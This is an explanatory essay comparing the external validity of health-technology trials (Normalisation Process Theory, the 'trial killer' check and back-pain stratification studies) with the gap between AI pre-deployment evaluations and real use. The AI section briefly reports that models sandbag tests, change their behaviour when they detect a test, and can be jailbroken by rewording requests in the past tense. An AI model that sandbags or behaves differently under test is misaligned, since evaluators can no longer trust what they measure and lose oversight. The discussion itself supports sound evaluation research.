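# Why randomised trials of health technologies often fail to predict routine use, and what the "trial killer" test implies for AI evaluations before release

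## Trials, routine use and AI evaluations

A randomised controlled trial assigns participants to treatments by chance. Medicine relies on such trials to find out whether a drug, a device or a new way of delivering care has an effect. Yet a health technology can do well in a trial and never become part of ordinary care. Murray, Treweek and colleagues (2010), in *Normalisation process theory*, argued that researchers could predict some of these failures. They proposed that researchers redesign or abandon a trial when the treatment, or the trial's own procedures, had little chance of working in practice, and called an analysis that leads to this decision a "trial killer".

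Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem. Tests help them decide whether and how to release a system, but the results can be a poor guide to what happens once people start using it.

### What randomisation secures

If doctors choose who gets a new treatment, they may give it to the patients they expect to do well, and those patients will do better than the rest even if the treatment is useless. Random assignment removes this problem because no characteristic of a patient, measured or not, affects which group the patient joins. Chance can still leave the groups unequal, especially in a small trial, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance alone would plausibly produce. If the treated group does better by clearly more than that, the treatment is the best explanation. A study has *internal validity* when its design and conduct rule out bias.

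*External validity* is the extent to which a trial's result also holds for other patients, in other places, under other clinicians. Randomisation does not secure it. The 2009 review *Making trials matter* cites Archie Cochrane's warning on this point, and adds that an unbiased trial can still have no relevance beyond the place where it happened. The reason is partly statistical. To estimate a treatment's effect in a whole population, researchers would have to draw their participants at random from that population. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* explains that they almost never can, because they enrol patients as they arrive at a clinic, and only those who meet the trial's entry criteria.

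Suppose a treatment cures 30 more in every 100 patients under 60 than the alternative does, and 5 more in every 100 older patients. A trial in which four-fifths of the patients are under 60 will find a benefit of about 25 extra cures per 100 patients. In a clinic where four-fifths are 60 or older, the benefit will be 10 per 100. The trial's result is correct for its participants, but a doctor at that clinic who relied on it would expect two and a half times the benefit that patients get.

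The philosopher Nancy Cartwright concludes from this, as *Randomised trials in context* sets out, that a successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some of the people in it. She holds that showing it will help people in another population requires further evidence. Many clinicians seem to agree. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, reported that poor external validity is clinicians' most frequent criticism of trials and partly explains why they underuse treatments that did well in trials.

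### Efficacy, effectiveness and normalisation

In 1967 Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch distinguished two approaches to trials. An *explanatory trial* measures *efficacy*, or whether a treatment works under favourable, controlled conditions. Researchers pick patients who are likely to respond, standardise the treatment and follow everyone closely. A *pragmatic trial* measures *effectiveness*, or whether the treatment works under ordinary conditions of care, with a broad mix of patients and some freedom in how clinicians use it. *The value of the pragmatic-explanatory continuum indicator summary wheel* describes efficacy as whether a treatment can work and effectiveness as whether it does work in clinical practice.

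*Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* retells an example from Schwartz and Lellouch, in which patients take a drug for 30 days before radiotherapy to make them more sensitive to it. In an explanatory trial, the comparison group also waits 30 days, perhaps on a placebo, so that the drug is the only difference between the groups. In a pragmatic trial, the comparison group starts radiotherapy at once, because that is what doctors would do without the drug. If patients lose more from a month's delay than they gain from the drug, it could succeed in the explanatory trial and fail in the pragmatic one, and both results would be correct.

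Most real trials fall somewhere between these types. The varied patients in a pragmatic trial dilute the average effect, according to *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?*, so the trial has to be large to detect it. Even then, a doctor learns little from the average about a particular patient, such as an 80-year-old man with high blood pressure and chronic kidney failure.

Treatments also differ in how many people have to cooperate to deliver them. A *complex intervention* has several interacting parts, usually delivered by several people. Telehealth, or care at a distance, is often a complex intervention. Suppose a general practice buys an online platform where patients describe a rash, attach a photograph and get a doctor's reply later that day. A trial may show that doctors diagnose rashes as accurately from photographs as in person. But the service works only if patients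 take usable photographs, a receptionist sorts the messages, and a doctor finds time to answer them on a day already full of appointments.

*Adoption* is the practice's decision to start using the platform. *Normalisation* is the process by which the platform becomes so routine that people hardly notice it. If the doctors still telephone every patient because they do not trust the photographs, the practice has adopted the platform but not normalised it. Murray and colleagues point out that normalisation does not prove quality, since doctors have normalised the overprescription of antibiotics. Normalisation can also end, as it did with typewriters, which were once routine but which few people now use.

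Murray and colleagues used Normalisation Process Theory (NPT), a sociological theory of the work people do to bring a practice into use and keep it there. *A theory-based analysis of the implementation of online asynchronous telemedicine platforms* reports that NPT drew partly on studies of teledermatology, the remote diagnosis of skin conditions. Even a pragmatic trial does not show whether a service will become routine, because the researchers stop recruiting and collecting data when the trial ends, and the clinic has to continue without them.

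### How developers test an AI system before release

A *pre-deployment evaluation* is any test of an AI system run before release to help decide whether to release it. Developers run most of these tests, and governments and outside firms run some. General-purpose systems get the most testing. One such model may write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on a computer.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be graduate-level science questions or faults in real software that the model has to repair. A program usually does the scoring, and *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) explains that this program is often a language model itself. Every model is given the same tasks and scored by the same rule, so a comparison between models can be fair within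 the test, much as a randomised comparison is fair within a trial. Developers use benchmarks to see whether a new version improves on the last, and buyers use them to choose between products.

In a *red-team test*, people or programs deliberately try to make the system behave harmfully, for example by searching for a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round its safety restrictions. Red-teamers can change tactics as they learn how the system responds, which a fixed benchmark does not allow, and the developer can use what they find to repair its safeguards before release. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that drew on more than 100 experts, notes that red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources. The results also depend on who is on the team and what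 instructions they have.

Testers can use either benchmarks or red-team tests to study a system's capabilities or its propensities. A *capability evaluation* measures what the system can do when testers push it to its best performance. This process, called elicitation, can involve giving the system more computing time, better prompts, software tools or extra training. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and to match them to what potential misusers could manage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

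These tests matter most for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, as Bengio and colleagues record. Many commitments in such frameworks require the company to add a certain protection if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Also in 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Governments use such tests too. At the US government's request, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", to allow time for capability assessments. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the public release followed on 9 July 2026.

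A *propensity evaluation* measures how a system tends to behave. A model may be able to write a fraudulent email but refuse nearly every time someone asks for one. Propensity results help determine whether a model needs further training before release and how much it should do without supervision.

A capability score at best performance is a cautious estimate for an official worried about misuse, since most people will get less out of the system than expert testers did. For the same reason, a hospital that wants to buy the system should read the score as optimistic. The score is close to what an explanatory trial provides, which is evidence that something can work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Kenya and the European Union, uses the term "external validity" in the same sense as the trial literature.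 Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to copy the conditions of actual use as far as is practical, which is a step towards the approach of pragmatic trials.

Developers usually report their results in a *system card*, also called a model card, which describes a system's purpose, benchmark scores and safety features. They normally publish the card with the system, after they have decided to release it. The card is therefore most useful to people deciding whether and how to use the system, and to outsiders who want to check the developer's reasoning.

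In most AI evaluations before release, a tester runs the model on a set of tasks, with no users and no comparison group of people doing the same work without it, so these evaluations are not randomised trials. The clearest exception is the *human uplift study*, which researchers can randomise. It compares how well people do a task with the AI system and with a baseline such as an internet search.

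Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, liken most AI evaluation to a clinical trial without the monitoring that follows once a drug is on the market. This gives AI evaluation too much credit, because a trial estimates the difference a treatment made to people, whereas a benchmark score only records what a model did. The paper also compares benchmarks to clinical lab results, which seems more accurate. Trials and benchmarks are still both controlled tests, and both raise the problem of external validity.

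### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They give three reasons for the gap.

Many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they claim to measure, a fault that testers call poor *construct validity*. On a multiple-choice test of scientific reasoning, a model may find the right option by a shortcut that involves little reasoning. Developers may also have trained the model on the benchmark's own questions, in which case the score partly reflects memory. Scores can also be too low, because in experiments some models have performed below their real ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Medicine has a partial parallel in trials that track a biological marker instead of the outcome patients care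 about. But a model, unlike a blood test, can look up answers online, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists among the ways models obtain scores they have not earned.

Good benchmark performance may also fail to carry over into use, which is again a problem of external validity. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. This is good evidence that the benchmarks missed a serious fault, but weaker evidence that only real use could have exposed it, since the researchers found the fault by experiment.

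A medical study they also cite comes closer to routine use. Across more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave some answers that were clinically unsafe or ambiguous. The finding doesn't include a rate, so it shows that such answers occur but not how misleading the benchmarks were. In another study, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) wrote code that worked, but people had to do significant work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. A test that checks only whether code runs would count that as a success. This case most resembles a health technology that works in a trial but makes extra work for the clinic.

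Finally, testers cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. A trial normally tests a particular treatment on a defined group of patients, whereas people use a general-purpose AI system in ways its developer never considered. Even small variations in a prompt can cause a failure. For example, researchers have got past a model's safety training by rewording a harmful request in the past tense.

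The evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed dates from before December 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since then. But none of the three reasons depends on the systems being weak. In July 2026 the Network was still warning testers about contaminated benchmarks and models that change their behaviour when they detect signs of a test.

The three reasons explain why a gap exists, but not how wide it is for a given test or which tests predict real use well enough to justify their cost. Murray and colleagues thought that health researchers could answer a similar question before a trial began by examining the work that a treatment and its trial would require of people. It is not yet clear how well that idea has held up in medicine, or whether trials and AI evaluations fail for similar enough reasons for AI testers to use it too.

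## The normalisation critique of trials and what "trial killer" meant

The idea of screening trials in this way grew out of British telehealth. Around 2000, policymakers and clinicians hoped that video links and digital images would bring specialist care to people far away and speed up referrals. Researchers ran many pilot studies, but few of the services became routine. *Characteristics of successfully implemented telemedical applications* (Obstfelder, Engeseth and Wynn, 2007) records the common explanation that telehealth had too little evidence behind it to keep the support of doctors and politicians. That explanation, if right, would have called for more trials, but a group of researchers around the sociologist Carl May came to suspect that how the trials were run was part of the problem.

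### Inside seven telehealth evaluations

From 2000 to 2002, Finch, May and colleagues followed seven British projects in dermatology, psychiatry, respiratory medicine, cardiology and oncology, and reported on them in *Integrating service development with evaluation in telehealthcare* (2003). Some projects used live video, while others used "store-and-forward" systems, in which one clinician sends images or notes for another to read later. Four project teams planned randomised controlled trials, and three planned service evaluations without randomisation. The researchers carried out 76 interviews with clinicians, researchers and technical experts, interviewing most people at least twice, and recorded 19 meetings.

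| Site | System | Planned evaluation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store-and-forward, general practice to hospital | Service evaluation | Finished after long delays; the team did not intend it for routine use |
| 2 | Live video, general practice to hospital | Randomised trial | Trial never run |
| 3 | Live video, hospital to community | Randomised trial | Continuing, after equipment problems and early resistance from staff |
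| 4 | Store-and-forward, general practice to hospital | Randomised trial | Finished, with major recruitment problems |
| 5 | Data transmission within hospital care | Service evaluation | Failed for lack of money and coordination |
| 6 | Video and data transmission | Randomised trial at several centres | Continuing, and its team saw it as a success |
| 7 | Live video | Service evaluation | Continuing, with some equipment problems |

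The team at site 2 lacked the staff and time for its trial, and only studied users' views. At the sites that did recruit, the group of suitable patients tended to shrink because clinicians using the equipment kept finding new reasons not to treat certain patients remotely. At site 3, staff excluded an unexpectedly large share of eligible patients because they worried about safety or lacked confidence in using the system. A nurse at site 6 found that winter brought more patients with the condition under study, but that many were too ill to manage equipment at home.

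Each exclusion made the recruitment target harder to reach and narrowed the population to which the result would apply, though many of the exclusions may have been clinically justified. A project's most useful finding could be which patients remote care does not suit, but comparing outcomes among the patients who remain will not show this.

At site 1, which was a service evaluation and not a trial, clinicians recalled 60% of patients to an ordinary appointment. If every patient would otherwise have had an appointment, the service saved 40 appointments per 100 patients but added 100 remote assessments. Finch and colleagues attributed the recalls to caution. Clinicians doubted that they had enough information for a safe diagnosis, and a manager wondered whether the procedure could be defended in court. The figure doesn't show whether recalls would have fallen as clinicians gained experience.

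Clinicians in these projects doubted that the systems were safe, but could only prove them safe by using them. A trial protocol therefore had to let them go back to ordinary care whenever they thought a patient was at risk. But if they did so too often, the trial would be comparing ordinary care with ordinary care.

The research also created extra work. General practitioners (GPs) told the clinical leader at site 4 that telemedicine and the research had both added to their burden, and they could not say which was worse. At site 3 the equipment arrived late, so the trial began in the busiest season. Patients were lined up on trolleys, and nurses could hardly turn them away for the sake of a study.

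This made the results hard to interpret. A research associate at site 4 could not tell whether the difficulties there came from telemedicine or from the trial. Randomisation solves only part of this problem. If trial paperwork slows both groups equally, comparing them cancels out the delay. But if nurses give up on the video link because they also have trial forms to fill in, the video group does worse than it would have without the trial, and the researchers will count the loss as an effect of the technology.

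Some of the people Finch and colleagues interviewed defended randomised trials. A statistician at site 3 pointed out that technologies gather their own momentum, and that health services had repeatedly adopted ones that did not stand up to rigorous evaluation. Service evaluations did not guarantee success either, as site 5 showed. But they let a team change the equipment or the clinical routine as it learned, and the teams that used them felt they were getting usable results. A clinician at site 7 expected the research to show whether the system was dangerous, but planned to judge its usefulness by how much effort it took, since staff would not use a system that was a struggle.

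Finch and colleagues concluded that evaluations of telehealth needed to be more flexible and to give more attention to "workability", meaning whether staff can use a system in their everyday work. Their study is good evidence that these problems occur but weak evidence of how often, because the researchers chose seven projects for their variety and interviewed the people who ran them, not the patients.

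### From telehealth to a general model

Also in 2003, two groups that had independently studied British telehealth pooled their data from more than 600 interviews, observations and documents. *Why do telemedicine systems fail to normalize as stable models* (2003) reports that a service needed four conditions to become routine, and that failure was likely if any was missing. Local enthusiasts often overlooked these conditions and seemed to treat a demonstration that the equipment worked as the main sign of success.

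*Development of a theory of implementation and integration* (May, Mair and colleagues, 2009) sets out four such conditions, drawn from telemedicine research published in 2003. A telemedicine service needs a sponsor among local or national policymakers. The health organisation has to build the service into its structures. The people involved must form a fairly cohesive group and agree on their roles. Clinicians must develop procedures that fit the service into their work. Good equipment does not guarantee any of these conditions. May and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions described regularities in the data without explaining them, and that they applied only to telemedicine.

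May (2006), in *A rational model for assessing and evaluating complex interventions in health care*, tried to produce something more general. May reanalysed material from 23 qualitative studies of British health care, carried out between 1995 and 2005, on subjects that included back pain, depression and telemedicine. The result was a model with four propositions, each of which names a feature that makes a complex intervention more likely to normalise:

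- *Interactional workability*: the intervention helps professionals and patients to cooperate during an encounter and to agree on its goals and outcome. A video link that makes doctor and patient talk over each other does the opposite.
- *Relational integration*: the intervention maintains or improves people's confidence in the knowledge behind it and in one another. A specialist who distrusts photographs taken at another clinic will ask to see the patient anyway.
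- *Skill-set workability*: the intervention matches an agreed set of skills and has a recognisable place in the division of labour. If photographing rashes is nobody's job, the photographs will be late or poor.
- *Contextual integration*: the intervention gives the organisation an advantage in carrying out its work, and someone has the money and authority to run it. A clinic has little reason to continue with a service if it pays the costs while a hospital gets the savings.

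An intervention that requires a radical reorganisation of work is therefore unlikely to be normalised, and May held that this was true even when many organisations had adopted it. Earlier theories of how innovations spread focused on champions and early adopters. May was interested in everyday users, who often have a technology imposed on them and then adjust it to local needs.

May acknowledged the model's limits. One person did the final stage of interpretation, and nobody could verify it while it was under way. Most of the data came from chronic illness care in Britain's National Health Service. May also checked the propositions against telemedicine services whose outcomes were already known, and some of those services had supplied data for the model. A good fit was therefore to be expected, and is little evidence of how well the model would predict new cases. May called for prospective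 studies to test this.

### The four components of Normalisation Process Theory

The 2006 model dealt with how people get the work of an intervention done. When May and colleagues applied it to further studies, they found that it did not explain how people made sense of a new practice, why they joined in, or how they judged the results. They added a component for each of these (coherence, cognitive participation and reflexive monitoring) and grouped the four features from 2006 under a fourth, collective action. They called the result Normalisation Process Theory.

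An Australian trial called MOVE provides an example of each. It tested a way for maternal and child health nurses in Melbourne to screen new mothers for domestic violence. Mothers filled in a health checklist themselves, and mentors and specialist liaison workers supported the nurses. May, Finch and Rapley (2026) analysed the trial with the theory in *Normalisation Process Theory: Its consolidation and application in implementation research and practice*.

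*Coherence* is the work people do to understand an intervention's purpose, how it differs from what they already do and what it requires of them. Nurses who had helped to design the MOVE programme understood it well. During the trial, however, the state government introduced its own screening framework and some staff left, and both changes disrupted that understanding.

*Cognitive participation* is the work of getting people to commit to the intervention and stay committed. More than 95% of the MOVE nurses agreed that work on family violence was important, but use of the nurse mentors rose only from 38% to 52%. A survey of attitudes before the trial would have overstated how much the nurses would do.

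*Collective action* is the work of carrying out the intervention with the time, skills and tools that people have. It was the strongest component in MOVE. Use of the checklist reached 96%, partly because mothers completed it themselves, so the nurse no longer had to raise the subject unprompted. But cooperation with outside agencies was poor, and referrals stayed below 1%.

*Reflexive monitoring* is the work of judging whether the intervention is worth the trouble and adjusting it. About 65% of the nurses in the MOVE programme received no useful feedback, and nobody audited the records. May, Finch and Rapley think this is why the teams did not notice that the referral pathway had failed.

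The components affect one another. Nurses who never hear what happened to the women they referred may stop referring and eventually doubt that screening has a point. This is one reason why May and colleagues treat normalisation as something people have to keep up, and state that a practice "requires continuous investment" from those who carry it out.

By 2009 researchers had used the theory on several projects and found it helpful. May and colleagues called this "road testing" and said they had not tried to prove the theory wrong. The theory was a well-developed list of the ways an intervention can fail to take hold, but there was little evidence yet on how accurately people could use it to predict failure.

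### The two gates

Murray and colleagues turned the theory into their "trial killer" check a year later. They had two kinds of waste in mind: trials that struggle to finish, and successful trials of treatments that never become routine. As evidence of the first, they cite a review of trials funded by two British public bodies, which found that fewer than a third had recruited their original target number of patients.

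Their proposal depends on separating the intervention from its evaluation. If a health service adopts an intervention, the intervention continues, but the consent forms, questionnaires and random allocation end with the trial. Because the intervention and its evaluation can fail for different reasons, Murray and colleagues ask researchers to analyse each with the theory, and present the procedure as a flowchart.

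Researchers start with the context. They identify the staff the intervention would affect, find out what concerns them, and consider what is likely to change. For example, a trial of a scheme to reduce smoking in public places may become pointless if the government bans smoking there.

Researchers then define the intervention, which can be hard. For example, if a computer system helps call-centre workers decide which emergency calls are most urgent, researchers have to settle whether the intervention is the software alone or the software together with the staff who use it.

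Next they ask questions under each of the theory's components. Is the intervention easy to describe? Will the people who have to use it see the point? Will it help or hinder their work, and how much training will they need? Will they be able to see its effects? The answers come from earlier research, observation, interviews and questionnaires.

At the first gate, researchers ask whether the intervention is "sufficiently likely to normalise to be worth evaluating". If they doubt it, they first try to redesign the intervention, as one team did for later studies after GPs saw little point in its back pain service. If redesign is impossible, they consider whether the potential benefit is large enough to justify going on and working to overcome the obstacles. If it isn't, they abandon the intervention to save scarce research money. Murray and colleagues extend the check to drugs and devices, since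 patients may not keep up a treatment that demands too much of them.

At the second gate, researchers ask whether the trial's procedures are workable. They list everyone who will have to recruit patients, collect data or follow people up, including support staff, and consider how the trial will affect each person's work. A GP with a full waiting room may forget to mention the study, so it may be cheaper to pay a researcher to recruit. A practice may have no time for a trial in the months when it is also compiling its annual performance data. Clinicians are more willing to join a trial that offers patients something extra than one that withholds from patients a service that has become routine. If the planned recruitment or follow-up is not feasible, researchers have to change the procedures or give up the trial. One team studying self-management, for example, changed an off-putting consent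 process.

A "no" at either gate leads to a box labelled "Trial killed!", so the trial goes ahead only if both answers are yes.

The gates separate two situations that call for different responses. A promising intervention with an unworkable trial needs a better trial or another kind of evaluation. The more tempting mistake is to run a workable trial of an intervention that nobody will use, because the researchers will finish on time and publish a clear result without seeing any sign during the trial that the result will not matter.

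Murray and colleagues see value in trials, despite the name "trial killer". They address their paper to people who run trials, spend much of it on how to make trials work better, and urge readers to use the theory in their next trial. The theory's current tools include the Trial Gatekeeper, which May, Finch and Rapley describe as an aid to deciding whether to redesign or stop a project before a full evaluation. It appears to serve the same purpose as the 2010 check.

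Other researchers have taken up the approach. *Implementation of a text-messaging intervention for adolescents who self-harm (TeenTEXT)* describes a preliminary study that followed the advice of Murray and colleagues. Before committing to a full trial, the researchers examined whether clinicians in child and adolescent mental health services could run the text-messaging scheme as part of their everyday practice. *Process Evaluation of a Randomized Controlled Trial With a Mobile Health Intervention* describes an unplanned use of the theory, which began after a trial of a phone-based programme for children with obesity was under way. The team examined the trial and the programme separately to understand barriers to recruitment, dropouts and how much people used the programme. An analysis at that stage can explain a trial's difficulties but comes too late to prevent them.

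Murray and colleagues set no threshold for "sufficiently likely" in their check, so two careful teams could examine the same intervention and disagree. The researchers who do the analysis may also have designed the intervention, which gives them a reason to be hopeful. If researchers approve a trial of something that never becomes routine, the mistake eventually becomes apparent, but if they abandon something that would have become routine, probably nobody will ever know. This makes the check's accuracy hard to measure, and Murray and colleagues said that the theory needed more testing in practice.

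### The wider charge against trials

Writing related to the theory often makes a broader criticism that trials capture only the early use of a technology, under study conditions, and so are a poor guide to routine use. The 2010 paper does not rest on this criticism. Different parts of the criticism come from several other texts, some of which support it less directly than others.

The point about study conditions has the clearest support. Finch and colleagues reported that clinicians and researchers knew the experimental work in their studies could differ considerably from a normal service. May added that clinicians usually adjust a new technology to local needs, and that problems follow when a trial protocol prevents this.

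The point about early use requires more inference. If a practice needs continuous investment, as May and colleagues hold, then a year-long trial shows only a year of that investment. May's contrast between everyday users and early adopters also seems relevant, but May directed it at theories of how innovations spread. Applying it to trials assumes that participating clinics resemble early adopters. This is plausible, since clinics usually volunteer, but May did not test it.

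Obstfelder and colleagues, who worked in Norway and were not part of May's group, give the charge some independent support. They noted that telemedicine researchers seldom mentioned or questioned the conditions during a project. The researchers also did not ask whether services with positive trial results were the ones that went into routine use. From more than 12,000 articles, Obstfelder and colleagues identified only 16 studies of telemedicine in clinical use. They could not read every article, and the further keyword searches they used to narrow the list may have removed other successes, so 16 in 12,000 is not a success rate.

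Only two of those 16 studies cited evaluations of earlier pilots to justify the new service. The rest cited reasons such as local needs, health policy and medical research. So a good evaluation was apparently not necessary for telemedicine to enter clinical use. The 16 share other features, such as close contact between promoters and users and early planning for how the service would run in future. But without a comparable group of failed services, the review cannot show that these features caused the success.

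A rigid protocol and extra paperwork can make a technology look worse in a trial than it will be in use, so these texts do not establish that trials always make it look better. May, Finch and Rapley describe the related error of concluding that an intervention does not work when nobody carried it out properly.

### How a large effect becomes a small benefit

A simple formula shows how routine use can reduce the benefit of an effective treatment. It is an illustration and does not come from the authors of the theory:

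average benefit = share reached × share given the full intervention × share still using it × effect when delivered

Each share is a proportion of the people who passed the previous stage. The average covers everyone who could benefit, including people the service never reaches.

Suppose a home-monitoring service lowers blood pressure by 10 points in patients who receive all of it and keep using it, and does nothing for anyone else. In a trial, the service reaches every participant in the treatment group. Staff deliver it in full to 90% of them, and 90% of those are still using it at the end. The average benefit is 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1 points. In routine care, the service reaches half of the eligible patients. Busy staff deliver it in full to 60% of those, and half of these patients keep using it. The average benefit is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 10, or 1.5 points, which is less than a fifth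 of the benefit in the trial.

The example assumes that the effect stays at 10 points for every patient who gets the full service and keeps using it. But the patients who continue may be those who benefit most, which would raise the effect among them. Patients in routine care may also be older or sicker than those in the trial, and respond differently.

None of the three shares is very low, but multiplying them together greatly reduces the benefit. A weaker treatment that lowered blood pressure by only 2 points would do about as much good if each share were 90%. The formula also shows how a trial can underestimate a treatment. If only a fifth of the participants had received the full service and kept it up, the trial would have found an average benefit of 2 points. Anyone who saw only that average could mistake a strong treatment that staff delivered badly for a weak one.

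Researchers at the first gate are in effect estimating the three shares, but the benefit in the formula also depends on the treatment's effect. If the effect is zero, as with needless antibiotics, the treatment brings no benefit however routine it becomes. If the treatment is harmful, normalising it harms more people. An intervention that passes the first gate therefore still needs a test of whether it works. A treatment whose effect could be large, for example because it might prevent deaths, may be worth testing even when the shares look poor, which is why Murray and colleagues allow a trial to go ahead because of its potential benefit.

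The shares can also change. They fall when people abandon a routine, as they did with typewriters, and they can rise long after a technology seemed to have failed. In Australia, the public insurance scheme had paid for private telepsychiatry in rural and remote areas since the early 2000s. *Exploring the Normalisation of Telepsychiatry Practice Among Private Psychiatrists in Australia* reports that telepsychiatry became available nationwide during the COVID-19 pandemic and that psychiatrists used it widely. Researchers who had judged in 2003 that telepsychiatry was unlikely to become routine would have had good evidence, and they could not have predicted the pandemic's effect by analysing clinical work at the time.

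## What became of the interventions first judged by this test

Murray and colleagues illustrated their check with three examples: a scheme for sorting and treating patients with back pain, a programme that trained general practices to support people with long-term illnesses, and the introduction of robotic surgery in Italy. They did not use the check to stop any of the three. Researchers later measured how patients fared under the first two, so the analysis of those two can be compared with what happened.

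### The back pain tool

Most people with back pain stop seeing their doctor about it within three months, but 60 to 80% still have pain or disability a year later (Hay, Dunn and colleagues, 2008, *A randomised clinical trial of subgrouping and targeted treatment*). Researchers at Keele University in England devised a short questionnaire, the STarT Back tool, to identify the patients most likely to stay disabled. It covers physical problems, such as leg pain, and psychological ones, such as fear and worry. Low-risk patients get advice and reassurance. Medium-risk patients get physiotherapy, and high-risk patients get physiotherapy from someone also trained to deal with psychological obstacles.

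In the service that Murray and colleagues analysed, GPs were supposed to complete the tool during the consultation and refer patients at risk to these physiotherapists. The GPs could not see how the service differed from what they already did. Many did not use the computer until the consultation was over, and they doubted that such a brief questionnaire was enough to decide a referral. Instead, they tended to base referrals on the length of the waiting list. According to the analysis, patients therefore did not reach the new physiotherapy, and GPs never heard the good reports that might have changed their minds.

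The study that Murray and colleagues describe as a trial called "ImPACT" was the IMPaCT Back study, which was not randomised. Foster, Mullis and colleagues considered assigning whole practices at random (*IMPaCT Back study protocol*, 2010), but the practices shared a physiotherapy service, so physiotherapists trained in the new approach would also have treated the comparison patients. The researchers instead compared patients who consulted in the six months before the change with those who consulted in the 12 months after it.

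Among medium- and high-risk patients, referral to physiotherapy rose from 40% to 72%. Over six months, patients in the later group improved by 0.7 points more than those in the earlier group on a 24-point disability scale. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.1 to 1.4 points. Among high-risk patients, the difference was 2.3 points. Average time off work fell from eight days to four, and health care costs did not rise.

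These figures are hard to reconcile with an analysis in which GPs ignored the tool and did not refer. How patients entered the study probably explains part of the difference. GPs put patients forward through a computer prompt, which contained the tool after the change. A GP who dismissed the prompt would usually have left the patient unscored and out of the study. Sanders, Foster and Ong (2011), in *Perceptions of general practitioners towards the use of a new system*, report that the nine GPs they interviewed a year after the change had used the tool with 47% of their back pain patients on average, compared with 30% for GPs who were not interviewed.

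The 72% may therefore apply only to the consultations in which GPs cooperated. If GPs used the tool with 40% of patients and treated the rest as before, referral among all medium- and high-risk patients would have risen from 40% to about 53%.

The analysis may also have changed the outcome. Murray and colleagues report that it led the team to add a GP who advised the others and revived their interest in the referral template. A useful warning will look wrong afterwards if it leads people to fix the problem.

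Sanders and colleagues add a reason to doubt that the practices had normalised the tool. They concluded that GPs who used it did so out of a general commitment to the study, and still considered back pain a low priority and clinically uninteresting. Such use could easily stop once the researchers leave.

### The same tool in other hands

The tool had already done well in a randomised trial, also called STarT Back. Hay and colleagues planned for patients to attend special back pain clinics, where a physiotherapist assessed everyone. Clinic staff worked out the scores, and specially trained physiotherapists treated the patients under regular supervision. GPs did not have to score anyone or decide whom to refer. *Implementing the Keele stratified care model for patients with low back pain* points out that this does not reflect usual practice, in which a GP sees the patient first and refers only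 a minority to physiotherapy.

Two large American trials left the scoring to ordinary clinics. *Evaluation of a risk-stratification strategy to improve primary care* (Cherkin, Balderson and colleagues, 2016) describes the design of the first, MATCH. The researchers randomly chose three of six clinics in Washington State to adopt the tool. Doctors at those three clinics had six hours of training, and physiotherapists had five days with an instructor who had taught physiotherapists in the British studies. When someone entered a patient's answers, the electronic record calculated the risk level and displayed the recommended treatments.

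Cherkin, Balderson and colleagues, in *Effect of Low Back Pain Risk-Stratification Strategy on Patient Outcomes*, found that staff recorded a score at about half of back pain visits during the six months of training, and at about 40% over the next 20 months. But the scores did not change what doctors did. The share of patients who had physiotherapy rose from 24% to 26% in the trained clinics and from 21% to 22% in the others. After six months, the difference in disability favoured the clinics without the tool by half a point. The confidence interval ran from a benefit of 0.55 points to a harm of 1.55 points, so the trial provides no evidence that the tool helped and makes a large benefit unlikely.

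Cherkin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the contrast with England. Nobody told the American doctors how often they were following the recommendations. They had more treatments to choose from, and these were less familiar and harder to obtain. For example, psychologists had few appointments for cognitive behavioural therapy, and insurance did not cover yoga classes. The American patients also started with more disability, with an average score of 11.8 compared with 8.4 in England.

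The second trial, TARGET, tested whether referring high-risk patients to psychologically informed physiotherapy would prevent recent back pain from becoming chronic. It took place in 77 clinics in four health care systems, according to *Stratified care to prevent chronic low back pain in high-risk patients*. In *Implementing stratified care for acute low back pain in primary care*, Middleton, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020) studied how 33 clinics at the trial's Pittsburgh site carried out the work.

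The designers knew that doctors had little time, so they gave the scoring to other staff. Patients could answer the questions on a tablet, and an automatic alert flagged those at high risk. Clinics received regular reports on the patients they had missed, and staff could earn small bonuses for meeting targets. In the clinics that offered the new referral, a member of the project team checked the records every day and followed up on missing referrals.

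Even so, staff scored only 9,030 of 23,913 patients with back pain, or 37.8%. The rate was 91.9% when front desk staff first recorded the problem, 29.3% when the staff who took patients to the examination room did, and 11.3% when the doctor did. Many patients did not want to discuss their health at the front desk, where mentioning back pain was most likely to lead to a score, and waited to tell the doctor.

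Middleton and colleagues give the share of high-risk patients referred to the special physiotherapy as 42.1% in their summary and 38.9% in their detailed results. Individual clinics ranged from 8.3% to 70.8%. The researchers found no relationship between how good a clinic was at scoring and how good it was at referring, though they had expected one. Front desk and nursing staff did the scoring, doctors made the referrals, and the two groups reported to different managers and seldom discussed the scheme.

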